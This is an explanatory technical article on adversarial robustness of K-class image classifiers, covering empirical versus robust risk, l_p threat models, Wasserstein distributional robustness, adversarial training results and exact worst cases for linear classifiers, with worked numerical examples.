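# l_p-norm adversarial robustness: training K-class neural classifiers to minimise robust risk

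## What does ordinary training minimise, and what does it miss?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to mislead it. Researchers have studied it most in image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate neural network assign the wrong label. They usually measure the change with an l_p norm, a mathematical notion of length, and set an upper limit, epsilon, on that length. The goal is then a network that correctly labels each image and every altered version within distance epsilon of it, whereas ordinary training has the weaker goal of being right on average.

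### Scores, probabilities and losses

A K-class classifier takes an input x, such as the list of brightness values in an image, and returns one score for each of the K classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the last layer outputs these scores as unrestricted real numbers called logits. Training means choosing the network's parameters θ, often millions of them, which determine the logits for a given x.

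Take a small grey image of a cat, 784 pixels in all, and a network with three classes: cat, dog and fox. Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, so the network predicts "cat". The softmax function turns logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so here it is 0. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class, here −ln 0.705, or 0.35. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, here 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. A positive margin means a correct prediction. If the picture had shown a dog, the same logits would have given a 0-1 loss of 1, a cross-entropy of 1.35 and a margin of −1.0.

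Users mostly care about the 0-1 loss, but a tiny change to θ usually does not change it, so gradient-based training cannot use it. Cross-entropy does have a usable gradient. If the cat logit rises from 2.0 to 4.0, the 0-1 loss stays at 0 while the cross-entropy falls from 0.35 to 0.055. Training on cross-entropy therefore still favours wider margins on images the network already labels correctly.

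These losses grade one image. To grade a classifier as a whole, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, starts from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of inputs and labels, together with a loss and a set of candidate functions. The data distribution, D, describes how often each kind of image turns up with each label. The standard risk is the expected loss on a pair drawn from it:

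R(θ) = E[L(θ, x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

With the 0-1 loss, this is simply the error rate. Nobody knows D, so developers collect n labelled examples and minimise the average loss on those instead:

(1/n) · [L(θ, x_1, y_1) + … + L(θ, x_n, y_n)]

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *RegMixup* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, credits the principle to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik and describes it as a "crude yet widely used approximation". ERM works very well when judged by clean accuracy, the share of new, unaltered test images that the network labels correctly.

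### What counts as a small change

A perturbation δ is the list of amounts by which someone changes each value in an image. For finite p, the l_p norm of δ is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l_2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the l_infinity norm is the largest absolute change.

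The choice of norm determines what an adversary can do within a given limit. The table shows this for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values (red, green and blue for each pixel). Epsilon applies to values scaled from 0 to 1, and "levels" are steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Norm | Epsilon | All of it on as few values as possible | Spread evenly over the image | Values that can move by 8 levels |
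|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 4 | 4 values cross the whole range | 0.3 levels each | 127 |
| l_2 | 0.5 | 1 value moves by 127 levels | 2.3 levels each | 254 |
| l_infinity | 8/255 | 1 value moves by 8 levels | 8 levels each | 3,072 |

An l_infinity limit of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to 8 levels in either direction. Under an l_1 or l_2 limit, an attacker must trade a few large changes against many small ones. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l_1 limit fixed and also capped the change to each value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, caps of 32 levels or fewer preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. Attacks on ordinarily trained networks therefore seem to keep most of their success without conspicuous changes to any pixel.

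The norm p and the radius epsilon make up the threat model, which defines what the adversary may do. All inputs within epsilon of x form the perturbation ball around x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, also lets the attacker know everything about the network. It sets epsilon to 8/255 in l_infinity and 0.5 in l_2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32 images, and to 4/255 in l_infinity for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still used these limits to compare 186 robust models under four threat models.

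Epsilon has to be small enough that the true label stays the same throughout the ball, since otherwise the classifier would be wrong to keep its answer. An adversary who may move every value by half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier can recover the label from that. The limits in use are far smaller. A claim of robustness also covers only the perturbations in its threat model, and Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, accordingly describe training against such perturbations as a remedy in a "narrowly defined sense".

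### The discovery of adversarial examples

People were attacking classifiers before deep learning became popular. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and others observed that spammers could get past simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, mentions a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments and argues that researchers working on deep networks later rediscovered much of what this community already knew.

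The new finding for deep networks was how little an attacker had to change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest perturbation, in l_2 length, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled several altered photographs "ostrich", although the changes were hard for a person to see.

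The researchers had expected networks to behave sensibly very close to their training images, because a tiny change does not normally turn one object into another. Much reasoning about why networks generalise relied on the same assumption. Ordinary noise would not have exposed the error. One small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, made no mistakes on its training images when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added. Adversarial perturbations of the same images, with an average size of only 0.058, reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the failure is hard to attribute to an accident of one training run.

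*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of how such small changes add up. Suppose the classifier in the cat example is linear, so that each logit is a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values plus a constant, and that the cat and dog weights differ by 0.05 at every pixel. An adversary with an l_infinity limit of 8/255 darkens each pixel with a larger cat weight and brightens each pixel with a larger dog weight, all by 8/255. Changing one pixel lowers the margin by 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016. Changing all 784 lowers it by 1.23, from 1.0 to −0.23, so the classifier now outputs "dog" instead of "cat".

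If the adversary instead picks each direction by tossing a coin, the changes mostly cancel, and the margin typically shifts by about 0.04. The harm comes from the changes all pushing the margin the same way. With weights of the same typical size, this harm also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed that plain linear classifiers are vulnerable to this. On MNIST, with epsilon at 0.25, one had an error rate of 99.9%. They also claimed that deep networks are close enough to linear over short distances to fail in the same way.

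In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST in the ordinary way, and it labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 6.4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing, when they altered each image with a single-step attack, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. That amount, epsilon, was 0.3, or 76 brightness levels. The change is visible, but a person can still read the digits because they are almost purely black and white, and after a shift of 0.3 a white stroke is still clearly brighter than a black background.

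On photographs, much smaller changes can fool a classifier. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, tested CLIP, a 2021 model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. It labelled 59.13% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 1.48% when an attacker could change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

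### Why a low average loss permits this

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why training settles on parameters that let them. ERM minimises an average of n terms, each of which depends only on the network's output at one training image. The average doesn't include the outputs at slightly altered images. Two networks that give identical logits on every training image therefore have the same empirical risk, even if one keeps its label across the whole perturbation ball and the other changes it under a small perturbation.

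More data would not necessarily solve this. It gives a better approximation to the standard risk, but the standard risk has a similar gap because it weights each input by how likely it is to occur. Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. If the pockets have almost no probability under D, errors inside them add almost nothing to the standard risk, however many images have such a pocket nearby. A classifier could therefore have a standard risk close to zero and still be wrong somewhere in nearly every ball.

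Adversarial vulnerability can't be explained entirely by the networks' limitations. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can represent a function that stays constant around each training point and still separates the classes. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

Training on randomly altered copies of each image brings some nearby points into the average, but it does little to reduce adversarial error. In the same 2014 experiments, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial MNIST images. A network trained with each pixel moved up or down at random by the full epsilon misclassified 86.2%, and one trained with milder random noise misclassified 90.4%. The coin-toss calculation above suggests why: random changes mostly cancel, so a network can keep its loss low on noisy copies and still misclassify the rare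 harmful combination.

The alternative is to plan for the worst nearby input instead of a typical one, an idea much older than deep learning. From 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a decision theory that includes choosing the rule with the smallest maximum risk. Robust optimisation, which became its own discipline in the 1970s, applies the same principle to engineering and finance problems with uncertain inputs. Mądry and colleagues placed adversarial training in this tradition.

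Robust training minimises, over θ, the average across the data of the highest loss in each input's perturbation ball. For the cat image, the loss in ordinary training is 0.35. In robust training it is at least 0.81, because cross-entropy cannot be lower than that once the margin has dropped to −0.23.

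## What is the robust risk, and which distribution is the worst case?

Robust training tries to minimise the robust risk, which many papers call the adversarial risk. For an l_p norm and a radius epsilon (ε), the robust risk is

R_ε(θ) = E[ sup L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here (x, y) comes from the data distribution D, and the supremum (sup) is over every perturbation δ whose l_p norm is at most ε. The supremum is the smallest number that none of these losses exceeds, which is the largest loss whenever one exists. The adversary sees each input and its label and picks a separate δ for each pair. It can always leave the input unchanged by picking δ = 0, so the robust risk is never below the standard risk.

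With the 0-1 loss, the supremum is 1 if the classifier outputs a wrong class anywhere in the perturbation ball, and 0 otherwise. The robust risk is therefore the share of inputs with at least one error in their ball. An input counts toward this risk unless its true class outscores all K − 1 others at every point in the ball.

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy on true class y is

L = ln(1 + sum over wrong classes k of exp(z_k − z_y))

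Every wrong class adds to this sum, while the 0-1 loss depends only on whether the largest wrong logit exceeds the correct one, so with three or more classes the two losses can have different worst points. Suppose the ball around the cat picture contains one image with logits 1.0, 1.1 and −5.0 for cat, dog and fox, and another with logits 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The classifier mislabels the first image as a dog, with a cross-entropy of 0.75. It correctly labels the second a cat, but with a higher cross-entropy of 1.03. An adversary maximising cross-entropy would choose the second image, which causes no error. This can't happen with two classes, because cross-entropy depends only on the margin.

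The definition is easiest to check on a line, where all l_p norms are the same. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs at 0, 1 and 3, which belong to classes 1, 2 and 3. A classifier outputs class 1 below 0.3, class 2 from 0.3 up to 2, and class 3 from 2 upwards. It labels all three inputs correctly, so its standard risk is 0. With ε = 0.4, the ball around 0 runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and the classifier mislabels the points in it from 0.3 upwards. It labels every point in the other two balls correctly, so the robust risk under the 0-1 loss is 1/3.

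Moving the first threshold to 0.5 takes it out of the ball around 0 without pushing it into the ball around 1. The robust risk falls to 0 and the standard risk stays at 0, so counting errors on clean inputs gives no reason to prefer one threshold to the other. (With ε at 0.5 or more, no threshold could protect both 0 and 1.)

### What is a ball around a distribution?

The robust risk is often described as the worst ordinary risk in "an l_p ball around the data distribution". Distance in this ball is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The phrase isn't literal, because a distribution is not a list of numbers and so has no l_p length.

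Picture D as piles of sand, each weighing as much as its probability. A transport plan, or coupling, lists how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The Wasserstein distance of order q raises the distance each grain travels to the power q, averages over all the sand, takes the q-th root, and uses whichever plan makes the result smallest:

W_q(D, D') = inf over plans of ( E[ d(z, z')^q ] )^(1/q)

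As q grows, the average depends more and more on the longest distances travelled. In the limit, the infinity-Wasserstein distance is the longest distance that any sand travels under the best plan. It is at most ε exactly when some plan turns D into D' without moving any sand further than ε.

The norm's p determines how to measure the change to one image, and the Wasserstein order q determines how to combine the changes to different images. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two as pixel-wise and image-wise flexibility. An l_2 threat model with a radius of 0.5 thus corresponds to an infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 in which l_2 is the ground distance, the distance between single inputs. The "infinity" refers to the order q, not to the l_infinity norm. Several of the original papers write p for the order.

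The ground distance has to reflect that the adversary may change inputs but not labels. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) sets the distance between two examples to the distance between their inputs if they have the same label, and to infinity otherwise. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) shows that every distribution at a finite distance from D therefore has the same share of each class as D. On the line, each class keeps its third of the mass, and the adversary can only change where on the line that mass lies.

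A Wasserstein ball fits this purpose because it includes distributions over new images, such as adversarial examples. Other ways of comparing distributions would not fit. For instance, a ball based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence around a finite dataset contains only distributions that reweight the images already in it.

### Why the two worst cases are equal

The robust risk lets the adversary attack one input at a time. The alternative is to let it choose a whole distribution D' from the infinity-Wasserstein ball and then to measure the ordinary expected loss on D'. Both give the same number:

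R_ε(θ) = sup of E[L(θ, x, y)] with (x, y) drawn from D', over all D' with W_∞(D, D') ≤ ε

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) gives a short proof of the result. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves it under general conditions, first for a single distribution of inputs and then, by averaging over the labels, for any number of classes. The argument has three steps and uses g(x, y), the supremum of the loss in the ball around x. The robust risk is the average of g over D.

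1. No distribution in the Wasserstein ball has an expected loss above the average of g. Take any D' in the ball. Some transport plan pairs each clean example (x, y) with an altered example (x', y) that has the same label and lies within ε of it. Because x' is in the perturbation ball around x, the loss at x' is at most g(x, y). Averaging over all the pairs gives an expected loss on D' of at most the average of g.

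2. Some distribution in the Wasserstein ball comes within any chosen margin of that average. Fix a small number η. For each (x, y), choose a point T(x, y) in the perturbation ball where the loss is within η of g(x, y). The definition of a supremum guarantees that there is one. Now move all the mass at x with label y to T(x, y). No mass has travelled further than ε, so the new distribution is in the Wasserstein ball, and its expected loss is at least the average of g minus η.

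3. Since η can be as small as one likes, the supremum over the Wasserstein ball is at least the average of g. By the first step it is also at most the average of g, so the two are equal.

In the example on the line, a third of the mass is at 0. Moving that third to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4 and leaving the rest in place gives a worst-case distribution. The classifier's ordinary error rate on this new distribution is 1/3, which is its robust risk on the original distribution.

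The robust risk is a standard risk, but on a distribution that depends on the classifier. Once the threshold moves to 0.5, shifting the mass from 0 to 0.35 does no harm. We cannot collect a fixed worst-case dataset in advance and train on it, because the worst case changes with θ.

The equality holds for any starting distribution, including the empirical distribution, which puts a weight of 1/n on each of n training examples. The average worst-case loss on a training set is therefore the worst expected loss over a ball of distributions around the empirical distribution. This ball might not contain the true distribution.

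In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) use the equality to defend against altered training data. The attacker slightly changes correctly labelled training images so that the resulting network does badly on clean test images. If no image has moved by more than ε, the clean distribution lies in the ball of radius ε around the altered one. The standard risk on clean data is then at most the robust risk on the altered data, so a defender can keep the standard risk small by making the robust risk small. In their experiments, training on worst-case perturbations of the altered images recovered much of the lost accuracy. The guarantee does not hold if the defender's ε is smaller than the attacker's.

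### When does a worst-case distribution exist?

For inputs that are vectors of real numbers, Pydi and Jog show that the equality holds for any non-negative, Lebesgue measurable loss, which includes any loss that developers use in practice. However, the equality doesn't guarantee that any single distribution attains the two suprema.

Suppose the loss at a point x' on the line is x' when x' is below 0.4 and 0 otherwise. For an input at 0 with ε = 0.4, the adversary can get a loss of 0.39 or 0.399 but never 0.4. The robust risk is the supremum of these losses, 0.4, and no distribution in the ball attains it. Pydi and Jog rule this out by requiring the loss to be upper semi-continuous in the input, which means that its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby. A worst-case distribution then exists, and the adversary can produce it by moving each labelled input to a single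 point.

Cross-entropy meets this condition for ordinary neural networks, whose logits vary continuously with the input. The 0-1 loss doesn't need it, because its only values are 0 and 1. If its supremum over a ball is 1, some point in the ball has a loss of 1. The worst-case distribution need not be unique. In the example on the line, the mass at 0 can move to any point from 0.3 to 0.4, and the mass at 1 and 3 can move within its balls without changing the risk.

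Under the same condition, randomness does not help the adversary. Some papers define adversarial risk with an adversary who moves each input to one fixed point, while others let the adversary choose at random among several points. Pydi and Jog show that both definitions give the same value as the robust risk. A random choice among several points in a ball can't have a higher average loss than the worst of those points.

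The definition of robust risk also requires the worst-case loss to be measurable, which roughly means regular enough to integrate. A supremum over uncountably many perturbations may not be measurable, even when the original loss is. With 0-1 loss, the inputs at risk are those within ε of the region where the classifier is wrong. Pydi and Jog show that, for any positive ε, some regions are Borel sets (the standard class of well-behaved sets) but their expansions by ε are not. If a classifier is wrong on such a region, its robust risk is undefined when the definition allows only Borel sets. They fix this by allowing a slightly larger class of sets that contains all these expansions, and they report that neglecting the problem has led to incorrect proofs. The problem doesn't affect the training of actual networks, because the worst-case loss is continuous when the original loss is.

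### Limiting only the average movement

The infinity-Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move every input by up to ε. A ball of finite order q with the same radius limits only an average of the distances moved, so the adversary can move some inputs further than ε by moving others less. Any plan that moves no mass further than ε also keeps this average within ε, so the finite-order ball contains the infinity-Wasserstein ball, and its worst case is at least as bad. Staib and Jegelka proved this inequality for every order, with equality at infinity.

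On the line, take order 1 and a radius of 0.4, so that the average movement must not exceed 0.4. With the original thresholds, the mass at 0 has to move 0.3 to cause an error, the mass at 1 has to move 0.7, and the mass at 3 has to move 1. (The last two must go a hair further, which makes no difference to the supremum.) The adversary takes the cheapest errors first:

- Moving the whole third at 0 uses 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 of the budget.
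- Moving the whole third at 1 uses 0.7 × 1/3, or about 0.233.
- The remaining 0.067 pays for moving 0.067 of the mass at 3, a fifth of what is there.

The worst error is 1/3 + 1/3 + 0.067, or about 0.73, compared with a robust risk of 0.33. The adversary had to split the mass at 3, which is never necessary in the infinity-Wasserstein ball. Staib and Jegelka show that a finite-order worst case may need to split one training example in this way. If the loss changes at a bounded rate, the effect of the split shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

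A higher order increases the penalty for moving probability mass over long distances. The table gives the worst error rate at a radius of 0.4 for both positions of the first threshold.

| Order of the Wasserstein distance | First threshold at 0.3 | First threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| infinity | 0.33 | 0 |

At order 1 the two classifiers are equally bad, and at order 2 the one with the higher robust risk does slightly better. A finite-order objective can therefore rank classifiers differently from the robust risk, so it is not just a stricter version of it. The worst-case loss over the larger ball is still an upper bound on the robust risk at the same radius.

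Bai and colleagues derived a formula for how much the expected loss can rise when the radius ε is small. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in that image. (For an l_infinity threat model, the size of this gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.) In the infinity-Wasserstein ball, the expected loss rises by about ε times the average gradient size. In the order-2 ball, it rises by about ε times the root mean square gradient size, and each image moves a distance proportional to the size of its own gradient.

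If two images have loss gradients of size 1 and 7, the average size is 4 and the root mean square is 5. To first order, the order-2 adversary therefore raises the average loss by 25% more than an adversary that moves every image by ε. The order-2 adversary moves the first image by 0.2ε and the second by 1.4ε.

Wider balls also appeal to researchers because they might contain the true distribution. Staib and Jegelka point out that if the true distribution lies within ε_1 of the training set, then protection at radius ε_1 + ε_2 around the training set gives protection at radius ε_2 around the true distribution. For images, though, the known bounds on ε_1 help little. The bound that Bai and colleagues use shrinks with the number of examples N as N^(−1/n), where n is the number of values in an input. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, this factor is 0.996, compared with 1 for a single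 image. Also, if the class shares in the training set differ even slightly from the true ones, the distance that keeps labels fixed is infinite.

### What training on wider balls has achieved

Finding the worst distribution in a finite-order ball is hard because all the examples share one budget. Sinha and colleagues avoided this by replacing the budget with a price. For a chosen γ, the adversary maximises, separately for each example,

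L(θ, x', y) − γ · c(x', x)

where c is the cost of moving x to x', in their case the squared l_2 distance. A duality theorem links the price to the budget. The worst expected loss with an average cost of at most ρ equals the smallest value, over all γ ≥ 0, of γρ plus the expected value of this penalised maximum.

The formula holds in the order-1 example, where the transport cost is plain distance. With γ = 1, an error contributes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 at the first input, 0.3 at the second and 0 at the third. The average is 0.333, and adding γρ = 0.4 gives 0.733, as before.

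Penalising the adversary for moving inputs also makes the search easier. If the loss is smooth in the input and the penalty weight γ is large enough, the penalised loss has a single peak, which simple gradient steps find reliably. In the original problem, by contrast, finding the exact worst perturbation of a network with ReLU activations (the usual kind, which have a kink at zero) is NP-hard. However, a large γ keeps the adversary's changes small, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate perturbations. The developer also chooses γ rather than the radius, and learns afterwards what radius it corresponds to.

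Sinha and colleagues tested the penalised method on MNIST, using a network with smooth activations. They compared it with ERM and with several forms of adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs that an attack finds for its current parameters. All the networks labelled at least 99% of clean test images correctly. The penalised method matched or beat the others against small perturbations but did worse against large ones. It took 5 to 10 times as long to train as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training.

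Staib and Jegelka were less successful with their method, which keeps the budget and gives each training example a share of it. They also used MNIST, with order 2, the l_infinity norm and a radius of 0.1. Their networks were far more robust than one trained by ERM, but ordinary adversarial training with an iterated attack did best, even though its adversary is weaker in theory. Ordinary adversarial training also beat their implementation of Sinha and colleagues' method. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not have found the true worst case, or that training against the stronger adversary leaves a network with more loss on pointwise attacks. As they raised the order from 2 to 7, the training examples' shares of the budget clustered around 0.1 and the results approached those of single-step adversarial training, as the theory predicts.

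These are small experiments on an easy dataset. Bai and colleagues (2023) used CIFAR-10 and attacked leading networks from RobustBench, most of which are defended against pointwise perturbations. In l_infinity with a radius of 8/255, the networks averaged 57.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of pointwise attacks. An order-2 attack with the same radius reduced this to 45.46%. In l_2 with a radius of 0.5, accuracy fell from 75.78% to 61.69%.

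The order-2 attack worked this well only with a loss that ignores images the network already misclassifies, so it used none of its budget on them. With cross-entropy, it left the l_infinity networks at 61.32%, above the pointwise result. The lower figures show that robustness within a fixed radius gives limited protection against an adversary who can shift budget between images. They don't mean that AutoAttack had overstated the networks' robustness at 8/255, since the order-2 attack can move some images much further than that.

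The 2023 paper proposed training methods but did not test them. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned five RobustBench networks against order-2 attacks for up to 20 passes through the data. An exact attack would require the gradients of the whole training set after every update, so they estimated the overall sensitivity from a random 10% of the data and gave each batch its own budget. The fine-tuned networks became more robust to order-2 attacks and mostly kept their pointwise robustness. The gains were smaller for networks originally trained with 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

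The case for wider balls is therefore strongest for developers who care about the wider threat itself. Sinha and colleagues reported the main gain in robust risk at a fixed radius, for small perturbations of MNIST digits, but Staib and Jegelka did not find the same advantage.

### Other meanings of adversarial risk

Some papers use "adversarial risk" for quantities that differ from the robust risk even under the same threat model. Pydi and Jog classify the robust risk as a "corrupted-instance" risk, distinct from "prediction-change" and "error-region" risk. All three count an input if the classifier fails at any point in its ball, but they differ in what they compare the prediction at that point with.

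To see the difference on the line, suppose the true class changes at exactly 0.3 and 2, so the original classifier is right everywhere. The last column is for a classifier that always outputs class 1.

| Definition | The prediction at the perturbed point differs from | Original classifier | Always class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust risk | the label of the original input | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Prediction-change risk | the prediction at the original input | 1/3 | 0 |
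| Error-region risk | the true label at the perturbed point | 0 | 1 |

Prediction-change risk measures only stability, so a useless classifier can score zero. An input counts towards the robust risk if the classifier misclassifies it or if the prediction changes somewhere in the ball around it. The robust risk is therefore at most the standard risk plus the prediction-change risk.

Unlike error-region risk, the robust risk can penalise a correct prediction, because it requires the original label throughout the ball even where the true class has changed. In the example, the original classifier is correct to output class 2 at 0.35, but the robust risk counts this as an error because the input started at 0. If ε is small enough that the true class is constant within every ball, the two risks are equal.

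## How does minimising robust risk differ from ordinary training?

For each training image, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) uses the loss at the image itself, while robust training uses the highest loss in the perturbation ball around it. Training with random noise takes less compute than robust training and uses the average loss over random perturbations, which is the same as ERM when the noise has size zero. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) defines all three risks.

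| | ERM | Training with random noise | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for one example | L(θ, x, y) | average of L(θ, x + δ, y) | maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) |
| Average over | examples | examples and perturbations | examples |
| Maximum over | nothing | nothing | perturbations in the ball |
| Meaning of a 1% error rate | the network labels 99% of images correctly | it labels 99% of noisy copies correctly | for 99% of images, it labels the whole ball correctly |

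The last row applies only to the images used in training. For robust training, it also assumes that the developer has found the true maximum, which attacks on deep networks usually underestimate.

If the noise stays within the ball, the average loss under noise can't exceed the highest loss in the ball. A low robust risk therefore implies a low risk under noise, but the reverse isn't true, because random noise rarely lands in the small pockets of errors that Szegedy and colleagues described.

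Noise training still suits some purposes better. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on imperfect equipment. The network might resist every small perturbation on 80% of scans, yet often fail under ordinary noise on the other 20%. A hospital would probably prefer a network that is right under 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an adversary could fool it more often. Wang and colleagues also found that one random perturbation per image is often enough, so noise training takes no more compute than ERM.

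In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in all three ways, using adversarial training for the robust version. The table's noise columns give the average chance that an image keeps its correct label under uniform noise of up to the stated size, counting only images that the network labels correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the data |
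|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |

Noise training made the network more resistant to noise but gave no protection against AutoAttack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was 1.25% after ERM, 1.08% after noise training and 47.07% after adversarial training.

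Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings robustness to noise "for free". This conclusion depends on excluding the images that each network misclassifies before noise is added. Multiplying each network's robustness by its clean accuracy counts those images as errors. Under noise of up to 0.03, the noise-trained network is then right about 93% of the time and the adversarially trained one about 84%. At 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, with 80% against 66%. For someone who expects only mild noise, noise training gives more correct answers and takes a tenth of the computation.

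Training on the worst of several random perturbations didn't solve the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues tested such a method, its accuracy was 41.79% under a ten-step gradient attack but 0% under AutoAttack. It also took twice as long as adversarial training.

### The exact answer for a linear score

In the cat example, small changes to many pixels added up because they all changed the margin in the same direction. For any linear score w·x, a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an l_infinity limit of ε, input i can contribute at most ε|w_i|, so the total change is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The adversary reaches this maximum by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Chan (2020) gives this proof in a lecture on attacks against linear classifiers.

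The same argument works for every l_p norm. Hölder's inequality gives

max of w·δ over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε = ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The l_q norm is the dual norm of l_p. The l_1 and l_infinity norms are duals of each other, and l_2 is its own dual. The next table shows the formula's results for an input with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, when every weight is 0.02 or −0.02.

| Threat model | Most damaging perturbation | Dual norm of w | Worst shift in the score |
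|---|---|---|---|
| l_1, ε = 4 | spend everything on the largest weights | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| l_2, ε = 0.5 | move inputs in proportion to their weights | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| l_infinity, ε = 8/255 | move every input by ε | 61.4 | 1.93 |

If each input instead moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the score typically shifts by only 0.035. The worst-case shift is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

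Weights of about 0.02 are realistic for this many inputs. Developers usually start a neuron with n inputs at random weights of typical size 1/√n, here 0.018, to keep its output on a steady scale. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the worst l_infinity shift then grows in proportion to √n, so an image with four times as many pixels would double it. Goodfellow and colleagues described growth in proportion to n because they assumed that the weights don't shrink as n increases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n rate for most standard networks before training. In their experiments it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but stronger regularisation weakened it.

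### Linear classifiers with K classes

A linear classifier with K classes has a weight vector w_k for each class. The true class y leads a rival j by z_y − z_j, and a perturbation changes this lead by (w_y − w_j)·δ. The worst fall is ε times the dual norm of w_y − w_j. The classifier is therefore correct throughout the ball exactly when

z_y − z_j > ε‖w_y − w_j‖_q for every rival j

This condition is exact for any number of classes, because an adversary needs only one rival to overtake the true class. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) state it as a distance in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. The size of the smallest successful attack is the smallest value, across all rivals, of the true class's lead over a rival divided by the dual norm for that rival. If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the attack may have to be larger, since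 a white pixel can't get brighter.

The class with the second-highest score isn't always the easiest for an attack to reach. The 784-pixel cat image had a lead of 1.0 over "dog" and 3.0 over "fox", and the cat and dog weights differed by 0.05 at every pixel. The dual norm for "dog" is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so an attack must change each pixel by 1.0/39.2, or about 6.5 brightness levels. If the cat and fox weights differ by 0.2 at every pixel, the dual norm for "fox" is 156.8, and an attack towards "fox" needs a change of only 3.0/156.8, or about 4.9 levels.

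Large margins alone don't make a classifier robust. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes every margin ten times larger and reduces the cross-entropy on correctly classified images, so ERM favours it. But the dual norms of the margins' gradients also become ten times larger, and the smallest successful attack stays the same size.

### A penalty inside the loss

With two classes, the perturbation that lowers the margin m most also raises the cross-entropy most, which gives a closed form:

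worst-case loss = ln(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w_y − w_j‖_q))

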